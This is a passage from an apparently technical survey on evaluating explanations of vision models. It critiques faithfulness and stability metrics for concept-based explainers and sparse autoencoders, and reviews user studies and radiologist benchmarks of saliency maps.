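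An explainer can score well on faithfulness, sparsity and stability using only the predicted label. Suppose it has one concept per class, and sets the predicted class's concept to 1 and all the others to 0. On Flower, its faithfulness would be a perfect 1.00 and its sparsity 0.99, compared with 0.80 and 0.48 for PACE. Its stability would be a perfect 0 whenever augmentation leaves the prediction unchanged. This is the concept version of the explainer that marked one fixed patch for each class, and it doesn't explain why the model chose the label.

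PACE receives the predicted label as an input when it infers the concepts of a new image. The regression therefore predicts a label that the explanation was partly computed from. The other methods may use the label as well, and a gradient of the predicted class's logit can reveal which class was predicted. For PACE the effect could be small, because its update rule divides the label's influence on each patch by the number of patches. Inferring the concepts without the label would show how much of the 0.72 depends on it.

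The choice of regression also matters. Wang and colleagues note that a neural network could replace the regression. This might raise the faithfulness score, but the explanation would be the same.

#### Stability and the training objective

A method that gave every image the same explanation would get a stability score of 0, the best possible. PACE's objective discourages this, since $L_s$ also requires different images to have different concepts, but the stability score would not detect it. As with attribution maps, the score can be compared with the average difference between explanations of unrelated photographs. If that average were 0.2, a score of 0.11 would be unimpressive.

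The augmentations follow a contrastive learning recipe that normally includes colour changes. If the test on Color included these colour changes, they altered the only feature that separates the two classes, so a faithful explanation should have changed.

PACE also has an advantage because two of its training objectives, $L_f$ and $L_s$, closely resemble the two measures. $L_f$ is the quantity that a logistic regression maximises when it predicts the label from concepts. None of the rival methods trains on these objectives. The results show that PACE learned to meet them and that this carried over to test images, but they are weak evidence that its concepts describe the model's reasons better than a gradient does.

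#### What the Color dataset could test

On the Color dataset, the plain gradient and PACE both reached perfect faithfulness, so this score can't separate them. The score also doesn't use the dataset's known answer. Wang and colleagues show that PACE's top four concepts match the four colours, which is encouraging, although PACE had 100 concepts available for a dataset that needs about four.

A stricter test would compare each concept's score with the area its colour covers. If an image is three-quarters blue and one-quarter green, the two scores should be close to 0.75 and 0.25, apart from the effect of attention. To test whether the model also uses these concepts, one could repaint the blue areas red and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies.

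The PACE paper's title refers to vision foundation models, but its experiments cover only ViT-Base. Kazmierczak and colleagues exclude models pretrained only on ImageNet from their survey because it's unclear whether such models count as foundation models. Results on CLIP or DINOv2 would be more relevant here.

### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on both CLIP and DINOv2. Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different concepts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured this by pairing each concept direction from one run with a different direction from the other, choosing the pairs π that match best overall:

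$$\text{Stability}(D,D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

A score of 1 means that both runs found the same directions. They trained each method four times and changed only the random seed. These are their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 142 |
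| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.54 | 128 |
| Original sparse autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.71 | 87 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 5.9 |

As a first approximation, they interpret a stability of about 0.5 as half the concepts surviving and half being new. But the average would also be about 0.5 if every concept had a partner with a cosine of 0.5, in which case none would survive intact. Reporting the share of concepts with a close match would distinguish the two cases. Either way, the score is well above chance, since the best matches between 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.1.

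Unstable concepts can still be faithful, because two dictionaries may describe the same activations in different terms, just as probes with different weights can give the same logits. But a claim such as "the model uses concept 417" is then partly about one training run of the autoencoder. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run.

#### Archetypal autoencoders

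Fel, Lubana and colleagues propose building every concept from real activations. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters and require

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where the rows of C are the cluster centres, each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction. Without Λ, every concept is a weighted average of cluster centres, so it cannot point far away from the data. On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 and left the reconstruction almost unchanged.

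Part of the gain may come from where the concepts start. In the paper's code, the cluster centres are fixed and each concept starts at the centre with the same number. If repeated runs share centres, their concepts start in the same places and may stay nearby. An ordinary autoencoder starts from new random directions each time. Starting it from the same cluster centres in every run would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

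Stability is also easier to achieve if the concepts resemble one another. A dictionary with 2,000 copies of one direction would score a perfect 1. The stable rank in the table measures how evenly a dictionary covers different directions. The archetypal dictionary's value of 5.9 means that a single direction accounts for 17% of its total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK autoencoder. The archetypal dictionary has not collapsed, since its effective rank, a second measure of variety, is 310, compared with 372 for TopK. But its concepts will match better by chance than TopK's, so the two stability scores are not quite comparable.

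#### Two further checks

One benchmark measures the cosine between the classifier's weights for each class and the closest concept direction. For a supervised vision transformer with 32,000 concepts, the average was 0.50 with the archetypal method and 0.29 with TopK. The paper calls this score plausibility, although it involves no human judgement. The score is relevant to whether the classifier uses the concepts, because a concept perpendicular to all the class weights can't affect a linear classifier. A moderate score isn't necessarily bad. If a class depends equally on four perpendicular concepts, its closest concept has a cosine of only 0.5, even though the four together describe the class perfectly.

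The other benchmark uses collages of four different objects, such as gems, drawn from 9 to 20 kinds. An autoencoder gets one concept per kind of object. For each kind, the score measures how accurately the best-matching concept detects it. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal method reached 94% and TopK 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 kinds of object and 80% with 20, so TopK's 81% is less impressive than it looks. Like PACE's regression, the benchmark tests whether the concepts contain the right information, not whether the model uses it.

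### Comparisons with random directions

Randomising parts of a sparse autoencoder can also show how much its training matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, by training three restricted versions of each autoencoder. The first keeps its concept directions at their random starting values, the second lets them move only a limited distance, and the third freezes the random weights that determine when each concept is active.

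| Measure | Crippled versions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known properties from a few concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing concepts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying for concept-based explanations because it comes from interventions on the model. Even in that test, training the concepts freely barely helped.

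The version with limited movement, which matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability, is less restricted than "random" suggests. Each of its directions only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A direction that starts out orthogonal to a real feature can still turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, so this version can learn a good deal.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. With realistic differences in how often the features occur, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. A rare feature contributes little to the total variance, so missing it barely reduces the variance an autoencoder explains. The feature may still determine the model's output on the few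 images where it appears.

These experiments used no images, so the numbers may not carry over to DINOv2 or CLIP. However, Korznikov and colleagues noticed that concept directions stay near their random starting points while the loss levels off early, which could help explain why concepts in vision models are unstable. If the same happens on DINOv2, two runs with different seeds would each keep traces of a different starting point. Comparing each finished direction with its own starting point would test this and take little compute.

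### Removing concepts from the model

The best evidence that a model uses a concept comes from removing the concept and running the model again. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this test to whole circuits, which are sets of concepts in successive layers that together produce an output. It trains TopK autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised vision transformer. In the last layer, it uses gradients to choose the k concepts that most affect the class score. It then works backward through the earlier layers, choosing the k concepts in each that most affect those already chosen.

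The explained score m is the class logit minus the average logit over all classes, so anything added equally to every logit cancels. To remove a concept, the method sets it to its median over the dataset, which is zero for any concept that is active less than half the time. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where m(C) is the score with only the circuit's concepts left in place, m(G) the score with all concepts and m(∅) the score with none. If these are 10, 12 and 2, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. The paper limits each value to between 0 and 100% and averages over circuits of different sizes. These are the results on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, with circuits of randomly chosen concepts for comparison:

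| | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, selected circuit | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, random circuit | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Score lost without selected circuit | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Score lost without random circuit | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Effect on later concepts, selected circuit | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Effect on later concepts, random circuit | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

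The first two rows are strong evidence that the selected concepts matter to the output, including in the two foundation models. Faithfulness depended on the selection method, falling to 65%, 59% and 51% with ordinary gradients and a simpler search. Circuits of single neurons did much worse than circuits of concepts, reaching only 32% on CLIP.

The two middle rows are less informative because removing random concepts already lowers the score by 78% to 90%, so a loss of nearly 100% is weak evidence about the selected circuit. Random removal may lower the score this much partly because activations with many missing concepts are unlike anything the later layers normally receive, just as photographs with holes are unlike the training images.

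Limiting the values can also hide errors. Suppose some concepts add 4 to the class score, others subtract 2, and the full model scores 2 above the empty one. A circuit with only the supporting concepts scores 4 above the empty model, or 200%, which the limit reduces to a perfect 100% even though the circuit omits all the evidence against the class. Including the autoencoder's reconstruction error in a circuit may also make it more faithful without making it easier to understand.

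The random circuits consist of concepts that the autoencoder learned, so comparing against them tests the selection, not the concepts. A stricter comparison, similar to that of Korznikov and colleagues, would select circuits in the same way from an autoencoder with frozen random directions. If those circuits were almost as faithful, the high scores would show mainly that the selection works well with any large dictionary.

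For a practical question, removing a single concept can be more informative than scoring a circuit. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the supervised transformer's circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti concept. The paper looked for misleading concepts like this in seven classes, using one photograph per class, and removed them. It then tested how well the model distinguished photographs of the real object from photographs that showed only the misleading feature. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (0.849 to 0.848). The improvement on other photographs is good evidence that the model had been using these concepts. A method that analyses all the training images of each class scored only slightly higher, at 0.917.

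## What people conclude from plausible explanations

The tests so far compare an explanation with the model it describes. They don't test whether readers misunderstand a faithful explanation or believe a false one. A user study can measure whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output, catch its mistakes or trust it to the right degree. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others, since someone could learn to predict every answer a model gives and still not know which are wrong.

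### Trust among laypeople and experts

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han and colleagues asked whether people's trust in a model depends on the faithfulness of its explanation or on its alignment, meaning how well the explanation agrees with what people already know. To vary the two separately, they invented both the models and the explanations. They drew the explanation maps in Adobe Illustrator and gave each one a very low or very high F-score (such as 0.05 or 0.95), their measure of how closely an explanation matches the model on nearby inputs. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

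The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. One task was to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught only the students the difference, so the students were the experts and the doctors were the laypeople. The doctors were the experts in another task, which was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. In the third task, both groups learned to tell two butterfly species apart, and their answers did not differ significantly.

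Each task had four images, one for each combination of high or low F-score and aligned or unaligned map. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much the average rating rose:

| | Laypeople, butterfly sexes | Laypeople, X-rays | Experts, butterfly sexes | Experts, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of alignment, high F-score | −0.10 | 0.23 | 1.50* | 1.81* |
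| Effect of alignment, low F-score | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.05* | 1.11* |
| Effect of high F-score, aligned map | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Effect of high F-score, unaligned map | 0.80* | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Asterisks mark results that stay significant after correcting for 36 tests. The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but the asterisks fit 0.05/36, which is about 0.0014.

The experts clearly relied on alignment. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats". A doctor is right to reject a model if a faithful map shows that it relies on the wrong part of the lung. But a map with an F-score of 0.05, as in the second row, reveals almost nothing about the model, so its alignment should not matter. The doctors still rated such models 1.11 points higher when the map marked the right anatomy. The students did much the same with butterflies they had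 only just learned to tell apart, so the effect doesn't require years of training.

The evidence about laypeople is weaker. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four effects is significant, and the largest effect of faithfulness in the table is among doctors. It's also unclear whether laypeople should trust a model more because its F-score is high. Someone who can't judge whether the marked region makes sense learns little about the model from knowing that the map is accurate.

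The paper also probably misdescribes its participants. It says the analysis kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four images themselves, which someone guessing would do one time in sixteen. But the published averages are multiples of 1/20 and 1/22, which implies that 20 of the 22 doctors and all 22 students remained. The researchers more likely removed people who classified all four images correctly, which would be a sensible filter.

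### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested real explanations of trained models with 950 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. Of the four methods, only Grad-CAM is post-hoc. The other three, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are models designed to be interpretable. The images showed bird species or ImageNet objects, and the researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

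In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If a model were right 80% of the time, 81% of the predictions they believed would be right, so their approval is almost no evidence that a prediction is right. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones, which would raise the figure to 84%.

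Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, the study had no group without explanations, so participants might have accepted most predictions anyway.

In the distinction task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own map, and picked the one they thought was correct. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also picked the one they thought the model had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

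| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Found the correct answer when the model was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Found the correct answer when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Found the model's answer when the model was right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Found the model's answer when the model was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

When the model misidentified a bird, participants using the maps identified the model's answer about half the time, but they identified the correct answer no more often than by guessing. Faithful maps could easily produce this result, since a model that confuses two birds may have no evidence for the right one. The result still weakens the case that such maps will help people catch errors.

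Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE gets unreliable answers by asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, and that it hides the activation values prototype-based models use to classify an image. These are fair criticisms of the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They matter less for Grad-CAM in the distinction task, where participants only had to pick an answer.

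### Predicting the model

An explanation shown during the test may give away the model's answer. For example, a map that marks one fixed patch per class would reveal the class. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this by showing explanations only during training. Each of their 1,150 participants went through three rounds. In each round, participants studied five images with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without explanations.

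One group never saw explanations, and a control group saw maps computed without the model. Usefulness is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations, so 1 means no benefit. There were three tasks:

- In the husky and wolf task, the model relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- In the leaf task, the model told apart two plant families that most people can't distinguish.
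- In the fox task, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In both animal tasks, half of the model's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals was no help in predicting the model.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
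| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Asterisks mark significant improvements. In the last round of the husky and wolf task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% without explanations. This is good evidence that people can learn a simple rule about a model from a map.

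No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that people needed to know what the model had detected, not just where. If the maps for both foxes mark the ears, people still don't know which ear shape leads to which answer. In support of this, the researchers found that the marked regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task. But with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could also explain the failure. Concept-based explanations would be a natural next test.

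Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and tended to be slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues conclude that current faithfulness scores are poor predictors of usefulness. Faithfulness may still matter, because deletion scores depend on how the test fills in the deleted regions and may rank the methods wrongly. Usefulness also depends on the task. People need only a rough map to notice that a model relies on snow, so a coarse method like Grad-CAM suits that task.

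### Agreement with human markings

In the husky and wolf task, a faithful map should mark the snow and not the animal, so it would score close to zero on localisation. Agreement with regions drawn by people therefore measures plausibility. It tests faithfulness only if the model uses the same evidence as those people, which is often what the user is trying to find out.

Localisation may not predict whether an explanation convinces people. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and three measures of how well the map matched the object.

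#### Radiologists' markings on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, as the reference. A separate group outlined the same findings to show how well radiologists agree. All the models were convolutional.

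Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference, averaged over the ten findings, was 24.0% worse than the radiologists' in the published version (26.6% in the preprint). Its peak fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, as expected from a coarse map. On two findings, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did.

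Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports the study as a sign that heat maps may not be ready for "prime time". That conclusion is fair if doctors are meant to use the maps to locate disease, but the study doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful.

For example, the network detected medical devices, such as tubes, almost perfectly, with a score of 0.969 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the map's peak fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The map may be wrong, or the network may recognise these patients by something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the problem lies in the model or the explanation method. Covering the device and running the network again would help to distinguish the two.

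#### Automatically drawn masks

*Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 position paper by Somani and Prasad, uses SAM2 in place of the radiologist. SAM2 is a foundation model that outlines objects from a few starting points. The paper measures how much of SAM2's outline an explanation map covers and how much of the map falls outside it. For a ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the outline on average. LIME and SHAP often put 30% or more of their maps outside it.

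These measurements suit the paper's main concern, which is using attribution maps to train networks that outline objects. A map that marks only a bird's beak is a poor guide to the whole bird. Somani and Prasad concede that such a map may still be faithful. But they also count a map as a failure when it marks a perch that the classifier relies on to recognise a species, although a faithful map should mark that perch.

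The outlines also depend partly on the maps, because Somani and Prasad took SAM2's starting points from the maps. If a map peaks on the perch, SAM2 may outline the perch, and the map will appear to cover its object well.

### The case for plausibility

An explanation can be easy to read without matching what people expect. For example, a map that marks the snow behind a husky is easy to read even though it looks wrong. One argument for plausibility is that an explanation nobody can read is useless, which is a good reason to make explanations simple but not to make them match expectations. Colin and colleagues' example of an unreadable explanation is a complete list of a model's parameters, which is perfectly faithful but which a person can learn nothing from.

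An explanation that doesn't match what the user expects can prompt a useful check. If the map explaining a pneumonia prediction marks the corner of the X-ray, either the model uses something in the corner or the map is wrong, and the user would want to know in both cases. Covering the corner and running the model again is a quick first test.

A match is weaker evidence, because a map that doesn't depend on the model can match too. Someone who checks only the surprising maps will therefore miss some problems, including spurious cues that they don't suspect and the maps don't show.

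In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the rating can't show whether the maps would look less convincing when the model is wrong. The clinicians also saw signs of reliance on image artefacts in 9% of the maps. This finding is more useful than the rating because it can be tested by covering the artefacts and checking whether the predictions change.

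### Judging explanations by the actions they support

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure whether explanations improve people's performance on a specific task, not whether people find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. They give the example of a map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. The map makes no difference to the patient if the radiologist had already found the lesion and the map doesn't help with the diagnosis or the choice of treatment.

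They propose that researchers treat an automatic score, such as stability, as a hypothesis and test whether it predicts success on the task in question, rather than abandon such scores. Colin and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared deletion scores with usefulness.

To show how rarely this happens, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers included faithfulness tests and only 11% included user studies. These figures are approximate, because the researchers disagreed with 12% of the 25 answers they checked, an error rate as large as the reported share of papers with user studies. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge and 11.8% ran user studies.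 Nearly a quarter either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

Judging explanations by their results seems right for people who make decisions with them, but it doesn't replace tests of faithfulness. A map could help a radiologist because it marks tumours, even if the model recognised the disease from something else. The radiologist would do well until the model was used on patients for whom that other evidence was misleading. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that faithfulness is usually necessary, though they allow an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

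Studies that measure task performance also need careful design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, which could explain part of both gains. Colin and colleagues criticised an earlier study for using the same fixed order, and avoided the problem by assigning different people to each condition. Adding a group that sees the model's answers without maps would show whether the maps themselves helped.

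### User studies with foundation models

User studies on explanations of vision foundation models still appear rare. Participants in *HIVE* judged explanations of ordinary image classifiers, and those in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* judged imaginary models. A model's architecture probably doesn't affect how readily people believe a convincing map, but it may well affect whether the map helps them predict what the model will do, just as it affects how attribution methods rank.

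*VisionLogic* (2025), which explains models through visual concepts, uses much the same study design as Colin and colleagues used. Participants study images with explanations and the model's predictions, then predict the model's answers when shown only the images. A control group gets no explanations.

*Believing without Seeing* (2025) concerns vision-language models that explain their answers in words to users who can't see the image, such as blind people. These users are especially likely to rely too much on an explanation because they can't compare it with the image. The paper proposes scoring each explanation partly by its "visual fidelity", or how accurately it describes the image. This score could warn users about invented details, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation is faithful to the model. For example, "The animal has stripes" may accurately describe a zebra even if the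 model recognised the zebra from the grass.

CLIP's errors with handwritten labels would suit a user study like the one Colin and colleagues designed. Participants could study photographs of labelled objects with CLIP's answers and attribution maps, then predict, without maps, its answers for new objects. If CLIP followed the label in half of the photographs and the object in the other half, participants could not reliably predict its answers just by reading the labels or recognising the objects.
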